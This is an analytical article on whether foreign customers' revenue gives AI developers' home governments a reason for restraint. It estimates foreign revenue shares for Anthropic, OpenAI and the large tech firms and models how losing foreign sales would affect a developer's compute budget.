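# Dependence of frontier AI developers on foreign customers and overseas revenue

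## How foreign sales could restrain a developer's home state

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, earn most of their revenue from their models, while Google and Meta also have much older businesses. Chinese developers include Z.ai and MiniMax. Frontier developers sell widely abroad, but each has a home state, the country whose government has legal authority over its headquarters and models. That government can regulate the company, buy from it, forbid it to serve certain customers or, at the extreme, use its models against other countries.

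Foreign sales might give a developer's home government a reason to hold back. If foreign customers supply much of the money behind a country's best AI, a government that drives them away also loses some of that AI. The idea comes from a much older claim that trade makes war expensive. Part of its appeal is that it would require no treaty or inspectors, only customers who are able to leave.

### What developers sell and why they need so much compute

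In *The finances of AI*, the research organization Epoch AI sorts the income of AI companies into five streams: consumer apps, access to models, services for businesses and governments, licensing fees, and indirect income through cloud computing and advertising. Most foreign customers buy access to a developer's models in one of three ways. A business can connect its own software to the model over the internet and pay by the amount of text sent and received. A person or an office can subscribe monthly to an app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Customers can also buy metered access from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which run the developer's model in their own data centers and share the revenue with the developer.

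Resale through cloud companies makes the accounts harder to compare. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic books the full sale as revenue, then pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the sale and did not pay for the compute. A Frankfurt bank that spent $100 on a model through a cloud company therefore added $100 to Anthropic's revenue or $20 to OpenAI's, depending on whose model it bought. This difference alone means that the foreign revenue share (the fraction of a developer's revenue from customers outside its home state) has measured slightly different things at the two companies.

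PitchBook (2026) put enterprise customers at 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. With metered billing, this revenue can fall quickly. A customer that has grown nervous about Washington may be able to send its text to another provider without cancelling anything. How quickly revenue could fall depends on how much usage customers have promised in advance, which an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists among the things investors still want to learn.

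Developers then spend most of the money on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity they use to train and run models. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for answering customers' requests. Together, these made up about 70% of its expenses. Epoch AI also found that final training runs were a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which a developer has to keep running to produce its next model.

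The bills are also growing fast. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Developers must pay for training before they know what the model will be worth, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Much of the spending is also mandatory once a developer has signed for it, so a developer can still owe the money after losing its customers. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of compute contracts in Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus, and 70 percent of that sum is owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

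### The argument in four links

Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows. It fails if any one link fails.

1. Foreigners supply a large share of the developer's revenue. This is false if the share is small. It is also false in the sense that matters if the "foreign" customers are mostly overseas branches of companies from the home state, which would be slow to punish their own government.
2. That revenue pays for compute. The link breaks if someone else would pay instead, such as investors, a parent company with other profits, or the state.
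3. A hostile act by the home state would put the revenue at risk. It would not if customers had nowhere else to go, or if they did not much mind what the home state had done to somebody else.
4. The government cares enough about the loss to hold back. This fails if officials never hear of the loss, or hear of it and think the hostile act worth the price.

The link from revenue to compute is less obvious than it looks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* credits rapid growth in "revenue and funding" for the speed at which Anthropic and OpenAI have added compute, and only the first of those comes from customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. With that much in the bank, a company could lose a good deal of foreign revenue before it had to give up a single chip. (It might still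 give some up, because investors who saw the sales vanish would be slower to put in more.)

A hostile act by the home state could mean cutting foreigners off from the models, reading the data that foreign customers send to them, or using the models in cyberattacks. Foreign revenue can disappear because customers stop buying or because the home state forbids the sale. Anthropic warns shareholders about both in its prospectus. As Zhou (2026) summarizes it in *The China Clause*, Washington could restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities, and Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models. This is decent evidence that the company thinks its revenue is exposed, but not about whether Washington would count the company's loss as its own.

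A hostile act by the home state would also not necessarily hurt the developer's customers. The acts that worry foreign governments most would probably target a rival of the home state. If American developers sell little in China, an American cyberattack on China would lose them little revenue there. Foreign sales would then restrain the United States only if customers in Germany, Japan or India left over an attack on a third country. Some might, but this is a much stronger assumption than that customers dislike being attacked themselves, and the two are easy to confuse.

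A loss of foreign sales that would matter to the home government today may not matter later. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if powerful AI brings very fast economic growth, sums that now look large could come to look trivial.

### Who can more easily do without the trade

Even if all four links hold, the foreigners might still have little influence, because they also lose something when the trade stops. The economist Albert Hirschman analyzed this problem in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Germany's trade in the 1930s as his main case. Germany bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in southeastern Europe. Both sides gained from the trade, but only Germany could threaten to end it, because the purchases were a minor item for Germany and close to indispensable for the sellers. Hirschman argued that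 influence belongs to the party that can more easily do without the trade, either because it gained less from it or because it can find another partner sooner and with less hardship.

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the loss a party suffers when a relationship is cut, before the party has adjusted. Vulnerability is the loss that remains after the party has found the best available substitutes.

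Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each sell $100 million a year, including $40 million abroad, and each owe $60 million a year for compute that they cannot cancel. If all their foreign customers leave on the same day, each company's revenue drops to $60 million, just enough to pay for compute, so each has a sensitivity of $40 million. Alder had been turning away domestic customers for lack of capacity. Within a year it sells them $35 million of the capacity that foreign customers used to buy, so its vulnerability is $5 million. Birch had already sold to everyone at home who wanted its models, so it finds only $5 million of new business and its vulnerability is $35 million. After paying for compute, it has $5 million left for salaries and everything else.

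| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign revenue share before the break | 40% | 40% |
| Sales lost at once (sensitivity) | $40 million | $40 million |
| New domestic sales within a year | $35 million | $5 million |
| Annual loss that remains (vulnerability) | $5 million | $35 million |

The foreign revenue share was 40 percent in both cases, so an observer who knew only that figure could not have said which government had more to fear. The main reason to be careful with this statistic is that it sets an upper limit on the direct loss of sales but gives little indication of how large the lasting loss will be. Sensitivity still matters, because a developer that cannot pay its bills during the bad year may fail before sales recover.

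It also matters how much Birch's foreign customers would lose if they were cut off. If they can move to an equally good rival for $1 million, they are in a strong position. If no rival exists and losing the model would cost them $200 million of work, Birch's government has leverage over them, even though Birch gets 40 percent of its revenue abroad. A high foreign revenue share is compatible with either situation, and can even result from the second, with foreigners buying so much because nobody else sells anything as good.

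Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150, roughly what nine companies of equal size would score. This suggests that customers have many companies to choose from, but the index doesn't measure whether those companies answer to different governments. A French customer who switches from one American developer to another takes business away from the first but remains just as exposed to Washington. If all foreign customers only switched among American developers, those developers as a group would lose nothing.

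Economists have recently tested Hirschman's ideas on modern trade data. Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes work by Ernest Liu and David Yang, who find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their measure uses imports and gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace, so it captures a country's power to stop selling. A developer that depends on foreign customers faces the opposite danger, that they stop buying. The finding therefore doesn't apply directly to AI revenue, but it is a good reason not to infer power from the size of an economy or a sales figure.

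### Customers, investors and suppliers

The four-link argument concerns only an AI company's dependence on foreign customers, which is one of three relationships people may mean when they say the company "depends on foreigners."

Foreign customers can stop their monthly payments, whereas foreign investors have mostly already paid. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If a foreign fund that had joined such a round objected to a US government action, it could sell its shares or sit out the next round, but Anthropic would keep the money from the last one. A large stake also doesn't always give an investor a say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

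Foreign suppliers have a different and probably stronger kind of leverage than foreign customers. One company does close to ninety percent of the advanced packaging that current AI chips require, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one country produces almost all of the world's gallium. Akimitsu argues that higher prices for such inputs would barely matter, because each is a small part of the final cost, but that losing one would stop production. Revenue from a lost customer can be replaced from other sources, while replacing a lithography machine would take years at least. So the fairly good evidence that foreign suppliers have leverage over American AI should not count as evidence that foreign customers do.

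A single firm can fall into several of these categories. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents it compute and resells its models. Because Amazon is American, this overlap does not make Anthropic more dependent on foreigners, but a customer in Osaka may be paying Amazon for access to Anthropic's models.

### The company and the state

Foreign sales could restrain a developer but not its government, and the argument is about restraining governments. A developer that fears for its European sales might promise to keep customers' data private, or decline a military contract. Its home state could then pass a law to get the data, or take the contract to a competitor. Conversely, a government might hold back to protect the country's lead in AI even when the developer's managers would have been happy to help.

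Patell and Guest use "restraint" narrowly, to mean a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. The four-link argument also covers lesser acts, but their reason for focusing on the government still applies, because the state, and above all its armed forces, would carry out those acts too. Patell and Guest concede that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI. They answer that the government can buy what the companies make, and already does, that the two may grow closer, and that foreign governments may believe they are close even when they are not. As an example of that belief, they cite Chinese military researchers who treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

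Foreign customers who see a developer as an arm of its home state will find its promises less reassuring, since they will suspect that the government can override them. They are also more likely to stop buying from it, because they have a reason to punish it for what the state does. A developer could therefore lose its foreign sales over an act that it opposed and could not stop.

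## How much revenue comes from abroad

Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese wire summary of the company's IPO documents. OpenAI's share is harder to work out but probably higher, perhaps close to half. Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also train large models and earn a great deal abroad, but most of that money comes from advertising, office software and shopping.

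The first step of the argument looks sound, since foreigners do supply a good part of the revenue. The exact share depends on what counts as foreign. The same contract can be classed as entirely foreign or entirely domestic depending on which reasonable rule is used, and the usual accounting rule is not obviously the right one for judging whether foreign revenue could restrain a government.

### Anthropic

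Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. At a foreign share of one third, about $1.5 billion of that came from abroad. Revenue rose to $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), which covers the November amendment to the prospectus. At the same share, foreign customers would have paid about $11 billion of that.

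A third of Anthropic's sales were foreign in 2025, but that share may have changed as revenue grew sevenfold. Spending by existing customers suggests that it did not change drastically. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over the year to September 2026. If the two measures cover similar customers, something like three-quarters of the new revenue came from customers Anthropic already had in 2025. But spending by those customers may have grown faster in some countries than in others. For example, American software companies may have handed over their coding to Claude sooner than German insurers did, which would have lowered the foreign share.

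A few very large accounts could also shift the foreign share of revenue. Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with none above 10 percent. On average, each of the five paid about $1.7 billion. If one of them moved its contract from a Californian subsidiary to an Irish one, Anthropic's foreign share could rise by about five percentage points without anyone new using the models. An estimate for 2026 based on the 2025 foreign share of one third therefore needs a wide range, perhaps 25 to 45 percent.

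Countries outside the United States account for a much larger share of Claude's use than of Anthropic's revenue. The September 2025 edition of the company's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, put 21.6 percent of use of the Claude app in the United States. Nearly four-fifths was therefore abroad, compared with a third of revenue. Most of the difference probably comes from what Anthropic sells. Subscriptions brought in less than 20 percent of its 2025 revenue, according to Eastmoney, and the rest came mainly from businesses that pay by the amount of text. The usage figures count someone with a free account as much as an engineer whose employer spends thousands of dollars a month.

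### OpenAI

The difference between foreign users and foreign revenue matters more for OpenAI, because its user figures are much better known than its revenue by region. Nearly 90 percent of ChatGPT's users are outside the United States and Canada, according to estimates by the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower that The Information reported when ChatGPT had almost 900 million weekly users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. But OpenAI almost certainly does not get nearly all of its income from abroad.

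About 5 percent of ChatGPT's users have a subscription, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, and these subscribers are unlikely to be spread evenly around the world. India and Brazil are among ChatGPT's largest markets by number of users, but OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) notes that its $20 monthly plan takes a larger share of income in poorer countries. OpenAI has responded with a cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States and around $5 in India.

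Heavy use is also a poor guide to how much users pay. OpenAI found that subscribers to its $20 plan in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used its models' reasoning abilities the most on average. These subscribers pay a flat fee, so their extra use raises OpenAI's costs but not its revenue.

A little arithmetic shows how far the revenue share could be from the user share. Suppose that 90 percent of users are abroad, and that the average user in the United States or Canada brings in *r* times as much revenue as the average user elsewhere. The foreign share of revenue is then

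0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × *r*).

| Revenue per North American user, compared with a user elsewhere (*r*) | Foreign share of revenue |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
| 5 times as much | 64% |
| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 36 times as much | 20% |

The last row comes from Pinterest, the image-sharing site. The Decoder reports that Pinterest earns $7.64 per American user and 21 cents per user elsewhere, a ratio of about 36. The gap is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plans to sell advertising, but the ratio is a poor estimate of OpenAI's current foreign revenue. Pinterest makes its money from advertising, whose price depends on how much the viewer is likely to spend. OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year in August 2026, compared with $40 billion a year for its total revenue in July, according to Sacra. A customer in France pays about as much for a subscription as one in Ohio.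 The 21-cent figure also seems to exclude Europe, which Pinterest reports separately and where it earns considerably more per user.

Spending inside the ChatGPT mobile app is a better guide to foreign revenue. The research firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that Americans accounted for 10.3 percent of the app's downloads since its launch and 38 percent of the money spent in it. So 62 percent of the spending was foreign, and an American download brought in about five times as much as a foreign one. The estimate leaves out business customers and people who subscribe through the website.

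Businesses now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra. Judging by Anthropic's customers, they are probably more likely than consumers to be American. If consumers and businesses each supply half of OpenAI's revenue, and 62 percent of consumer revenue and a third of business revenue come from abroad, the overall foreign share is about 48 percent. It rises to 56 percent if half of business revenue is foreign instead of a third. It falls to 40 percent if half of consumer revenue and 30 percent of business revenue are foreign.

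An estimate that OpenAI earns 40 to 55 percent of its revenue abroad therefore seems reasonable, but it is a guess based partly on arithmetic, and an official figure should replace it when one is available. That may take a while because, although OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since ruled out a listing this year.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX

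The larger companies have reported sales by region for years. Their annual reports show that the United States supplied 49 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, 69 percent of Amazon's in 2024, and 51 percent of Microsoft's in the year to June 2025. Meta groups the United States with Canada, and together they supplied 38 percent of its 2024 revenue. These shares change slowly (Alphabet's American share stayed between 46 and 49 percent from 2019 to 2024), so they are likely to be roughly right for 2026.

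These company-wide foreign shares are roughly right, but they are a poor measure of foreign demand for AI. Google's cloud business, through which companies buy access to its Gemini models, supplied only about 12 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2024, and most of that was for ordinary storage and computing. Amazon's foreign share mostly reflects how much people in Germany, Britain and Japan buy from its website. Its cloud division, which resells Claude and other models, supplied about a sixth of the company's revenue. If foreign demand for AI had doubled or vanished, neither company's foreign share would have changed much.

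Meta earns nearly all of its revenue from advertisers, and it reports that revenue by the advertiser's address, not by where people see the advertisements. In 2024 it took in $18.35 billion from customers in China, 11 percent of its revenue, although China blocks Facebook and Instagram. These customers were largely exporters advertising to shoppers in other countries. Almost none of the revenue from China came from selling AI models.

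SpaceX has owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026. SpaceX's foreign share of revenue would mainly reflect customers for satellite internet and rocket launches, so it would be an even worse guide to where Grok's paying customers are.

The company-wide shares still matter because Alphabet and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising profits. A foreign boycott of their advertising would therefore affect their AI budgets even if they had never sold a model abroad. Their whole foreign business is exposed to a dispute between their home government and other countries. But protecting that business would mean protecting search, social media and online shopping, which the government already had reason to do before frontier AI existed.

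### How one contract can count as domestic or foreign

Microsoft says in a footnote to its regional figures that the US total includes billings to computer makers and some multinational organizations, because the company considers it impracticable to determine where that revenue comes from. An AI developer whose sales grew twelvefold in a year is unlikely to trace its revenue much better than Microsoft, which has sold software for decades.

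Suppose a pump manufacturer based in Stuttgart signs a contract worth $12 million a year for access to an American developer's model. The manufacturer buys all its software through a subsidiary in Atlanta, so the bill goes there. Employees in Germany account for 60 percent of the use, those in Atlanta for 30 percent and those in Singapore for 10 percent. The company pays through Amazon, which is based in Seattle.

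| Rule for locating the sale | Foreign revenue from the contract |
|---|---|
| Address on the bill (Atlanta) | $0 |
| Headquarters of the cloud reseller (Seattle) | $0 |
| Where employees use the model | $8.4 million |
| Headquarters of the buyer (Stuttgart) | $12 million |

A company's accounts would most likely follow the billing address and treat the whole contract as American. But this section measures foreign revenue to estimate how much a developer would lose if its home state behaved badly, and classifying the contract by billing address would hide that loss. If Germans turned against American AI, the customer would decide in Stuttgart whether to cancel, and the developer could lose all $12 million. If the US government instead banned use of the model outside the United States, the developer would lose the $8.4 million that pays for use in Germany and Singapore and might keep the rest.

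Billing addresses can just as easily overstate foreign revenue. If a Californian company buys $12 million of access through a subsidiary in Dublin, mostly for engineers in San Jose, the sale is recorded as Irish, although nobody in Ireland decided to buy the model and few people there use it.

If a developer has both contracts and reports $33 million of its $100 million revenue as foreign, counting the Stuttgart group's contract as foreign would raise the foreign share to 45 percent. Changing only the Californian company's contract, by counting it as domestic, would lower the share to 21 percent. Making both changes would leave the share at 33 percent but change which revenue it includes.

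Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* counts eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue among Anthropic's paying users, and companies of that size mostly operate across borders. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting network, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra, and most of its staff work outside the United States. The 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026 supplied 74 percent of its revenue, so their purchasing decisions have a good deal of influence on its foreign revenue share.

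The share of revenue billed to foreign addresses understates foreign use when American multinationals buy at home for staff abroad, but it overstates how much purchasing is decided abroad when foreign subsidiaries buy on behalf of American parents. It isn't clear which error is larger. For the argument about restraint, this means the reported share isn't a firm upper limit on the sales a developer could lose, since some customers who might leave over American conduct may be recorded as American.

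### Sales through cloud companies

Resale also complicates the count. About 47 percent of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney. The customer for each of these sales could be counted as either the cloud company or the business that buys through it.

In the extreme case, if Anthropic placed every one of those sales at the cloud company's American address, the foreign third of revenue would come entirely from the 53 percent of sales made directly, so 63 percent of direct sales would be foreign. If the same share of sales through the cloud companies went to foreign businesses, the true foreign share for the whole company would also be 63 percent, nearly twice the reported one.

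Anthropic probably sorts these sales by the final customer's country instead of the cloud company's. It books resales at their full price, which American accounting rules generally allow only if a company treats the final customer as its own. It would be strange to count a bank in Frankfurt as the customer when adding up revenue but Amazon as the customer when sorting that revenue by country. Even then, Anthropic would depend on the location the cloud company reported. Amazon's cloud division generally bills its European customers through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, so a German customer could easily be recorded under another country.

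When a company records only its own cut of a resale, as OpenAI does for certain sales through Microsoft, its reported foreign share falls if its resold business is more foreign than its direct business. Suppose a developer's customers spend $600 at home and $200 abroad directly, and another $200 abroad through cloud companies. If the developer records the full amount, its revenue is $1,000 and its foreign share is 40 percent. If it records only a fifth of the resold amount, its revenue is $840, of which $240 is foreign, and the share is 29 percent, even though customers spent the same amount.

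That example assumes that all the resold business is abroad, which makes the difference as large as possible. If the same share of direct and resold business came from abroad, the accounting method would change total revenue but not the foreign share. It is unclear where OpenAI falls between these cases, but an 11-point difference is enough to change whether it ranks above or below Anthropic, so comparisons between the two deserve little weight.

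### Sales into countries that Anthropic does not serve

Some foreign revenue comes from places where a developer does not intend to sell. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the ban to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that organization operates. A later version of the rules, in force since November 12, 2026, also bases eligibility on both location and ownership, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

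Chinese companies found ways around the ban, according to a July 2026 Financial Times report summarized in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Ant, the payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions that they reached through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Other companies used Claude through foreign subsidiaries on cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure. These workarounds broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break American or Chinese law.

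In a table of revenue by country, Ant's payments would probably appear under Singapore. The ByteDance engineers' payments could appear under almost any country, including the United States, depending on the address each engineer gave when subscribing. So Chinese demand for Claude may be large but barely show up in the accounts, and part of it may count as domestic revenue.

One relevant figure is Anthropic's estimate that customers it identified as breaking its rules supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate covers revenue from services provided before Anthropic limited or ended the accounts' access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic's filing does not identify the customers.

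The estimate probably includes sales into unsupported countries, because Anthropic's November amendment refers to violations of "usage policies or commercial terms". Anthropic's restrictions on ownership are part of its terms of service, and at least one of its standard contracts, the data agreement for schools, requires customers to comply with both the Usage Policy and the policy on supported countries. A banned Chinese subsidiary would therefore be breaking the commercial terms even if it used Claude only to fix bugs. The words "usage policies" alone might not cover a Chinese company that used Claude for ordinary programming, because the Usage Policy mostly concerns what people do with Claude, such as running networks of fake accounts, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists the Supported Regions Policy as a separate document.

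The share of the 5 to 7 percent that comes from such customers is unknown, because the figure puts an American spammer in the same category as a bank's subsidiary in Singapore. The estimate also leaves out some revenue, since it covers only customers whom Anthropic has caught. The company expanded its detection systems in August and September, and it has warned that the estimate could change as it uncovers more and that some users could return through replacement accounts.

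Even on extreme assumptions, though, this would not greatly change Anthropic's foreign share. Suppose all of the rule-breaking revenue came from unsupported countries, Anthropic recorded all of it as foreign, and a third of its 2026 revenue was foreign. Banned customers would then account for 15 to 21 percent of foreign revenue. Removing them all would lower the foreign share from 33 percent to between 28 and 30 percent, a smaller change than a couple of large contracts could produce.

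This revenue carries less political weight than its size suggests, because Anthropic is already trying to get rid of it and the threat of losing it would do little to restrain Washington. Other American developers may have more of this business and consider it legitimate. In its reply to the Financial Times, Anthropic described itself as the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies incorporated outside China. If that is right, OpenAI or Google could sell to a Chinese company's Singapore branch without breaking their own rules.

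### The shares compared

The last column of the table below rates how well each share indicates foreign sales of AI. Even a precise, audited figure can get a low rating if it mostly measures something else.

| Company | Revenue from outside the US | Period | Basis | Reliability for AI sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 33% | 2025 | IPO documents, as reported by Eastmoney | Good for 2025, fair for 2026 |
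| OpenAI | Roughly 40% to 55% | 2025 to 2026 | Estimate from app spending and the business share of revenue | Low |
| Alphabet | 51% | 2024 | Annual report | Low, since most revenue is from advertising |
| Microsoft | 49% | Year to June 2025 | Annual report | Low, since AI is mixed with other software and cloud sales |
| Amazon | 31% | 2024 | Annual report | Very low, since most revenue is from retail |
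| Meta | 62%, counting Canada as domestic | 2024 | Annual report | Very low, since nearly all revenue is from advertising |
| SpaceX (xAI) | — | — | — | Very low for any company-wide share, because of satellite internet and launches |

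## How revenue from abroad pays for compute

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic recognized $33.2 billion of revenue for services already provided, and its compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion. According to Sacra, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic could therefore have covered its running costs over those months without investors' money. Roughly a third of its revenue probably came from abroad.

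This supports the second link of the argument, but that link also depends on whether Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic raised another $79 billion in November. Working out how much compute depends on foreign customers therefore requires knowing what Anthropic would do without them.

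### Where a dollar of sales goes

Suppose a hospital group in Lyon uses Claude through Amazon and is billed $100, of which Amazon keeps an assumed $20. Anthropic receives the remaining $80, which helps pay for its staff, the chips that processed the hospital group's requests, and the chips its researchers are using to develop the next model. Amazon supplies many of those chips, so some of the money goes back to Amazon.

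Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show revenue of $16.96 billion from all customers and compute costs of $9.86 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that compute took an average of 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. Adjusted operating income, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash donations, was $2.46 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), or about 15 cents of each dollar. The other 27 cents covered salaries, marketing, the cloud companies' share and all other expenses.

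Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on things other than serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Compute as a whole cost 55 cents per dollar, so about 40 cents went to research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing in the same six months, but this exceeds the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all compute, so it probably includes other research costs.) The average foreign customer therefore covered the compute cost of its own answers and contributed more than twice that amount to other compute, including compute for the next models.

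Compute took a larger share in the third quarter because Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of it at short notice. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), that capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what the company buys under long contracts. The expense helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic's $104 billion net loss for the nine months is nearly irrelevant here, because about $94 billion of it was a non-cash loss that arose when convertible notes and similar instruments rose in value along with the company.

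### OpenAI's customers covered much less

OpenAI's revenue covered about 38% of its costs in 2025. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, according to figures from its audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* and the Financial Times verified. Revenue was this far below costs even though it beat the company's own target, as Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

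DoNews' *OpenAI财务数据* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same accounts, breaks down what OpenAI paid Microsoft, then its main supplier of compute. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving customers. Together these payments exceeded its revenue, and investors covered the shortfall. OpenAI finished the year with about $25 billion in cash and raised $122 billion in 2026.

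If 48 percent of OpenAI's revenue was foreign, foreign customers covered about 18 percent of its costs. At Anthropic, where a third of revenue was foreign, they covered about 32 percent of operating costs in the first nine months of 2026. So OpenAI depended less on foreign sales to cover its costs, despite its higher foreign share. However, OpenAI's figure comes from a loss-making year, and its revenue has grown a lot since, while Anthropic's comes from months when it nearly broke even.

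### The formula for lost funds

A developer that loses a dollar of foreign sales loses less than a dollar to spend. It no longer has to serve that customer, and it no longer owes a cloud company a share of the sale. So

funds lost = *fR*(1 − *c* − *s*),

where *R* is revenue, *f* is the foreign share, *c* is the serving cost that the developer avoids and *s* is the reseller's cut. Both *c* and *s* are fractions of revenue.

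For Anthropic's third quarter, *R* is $16.96 billion. The other three values are assumptions, some better than others:

- *f* = 1/3, the share for 2025 carried forward.
- *c* = 0.15, from the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026.
- *s* = 0.10, which would be right if cloud companies handle about half of foreign sales and keep a fifth of each. This is the weakest of the three, although the accounts do limit it. If everything except compute took only 27 cents per dollar, the average cut across all customers must have been well below that.

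Foreign revenue is then $5.65 billion, and the funds lost are $5.65 billion × 0.75, or about $4.2 billion for the quarter. Anthropic's operations brought in around $2.7 billion of cash that quarter, based on subtracting Mowshowitz's first-half figure of $3.9 billion from the nine-month figure. Without its foreign customers, Anthropic would have had to draw on about $1.5 billion of savings.

The value of *c* is disputed, but it seems most likely to be between 0.15 and 0.30. In the third-quarter accounts, compute for every purpose took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. Epoch AI estimated that serving made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and the same split in the third quarter would give a *c* of 0.23. Margin estimates could imply a higher value. Futurum Group put Anthropic's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at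 roughly 50 percent in mid-2026, and an analyst interviewed by Morningstar estimated margins of 44 percent. If both mean gross margin, *c* would be between 0.50 and 0.56, but a serving cost of 56 cents would have left only two cents of third-quarter compute spending for research.

| Serving cost avoided (*c*) | Funds lost in the quarter | As a share of the quarter's compute expense |
|---|---|---|
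| 0 (nothing saved) | $5.1 billion | 52% |
| 0.15 | $4.2 billion | 43% |
| 0.30 | $3.4 billion | 34% |
| 0.50 | $2.3 billion | 23% |

The foreign share affects the loss about as much. With *c* at 0.15, the loss would be $3.2 billion if the foreign share were 25 percent and $5.7 billion if it were 45 percent.

The formula is harder to apply to OpenAI because of its free users. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which implies a total cost of revenue near $7.5 billion, or 57 cents per dollar of sales. Nearly 90 percent of ChatGPT's users are outside the United States and Canada, and few of them pay. If the $7.5 billion includes the cost of serving free users, and costs are proportional to the number of users, then serving everyone abroad cost $6.7 billion in 2025, slightly more than the roughly $6.3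 billion that foreign customers paid. On those assumptions, OpenAI would have had more money to spend that year without its foreign users.

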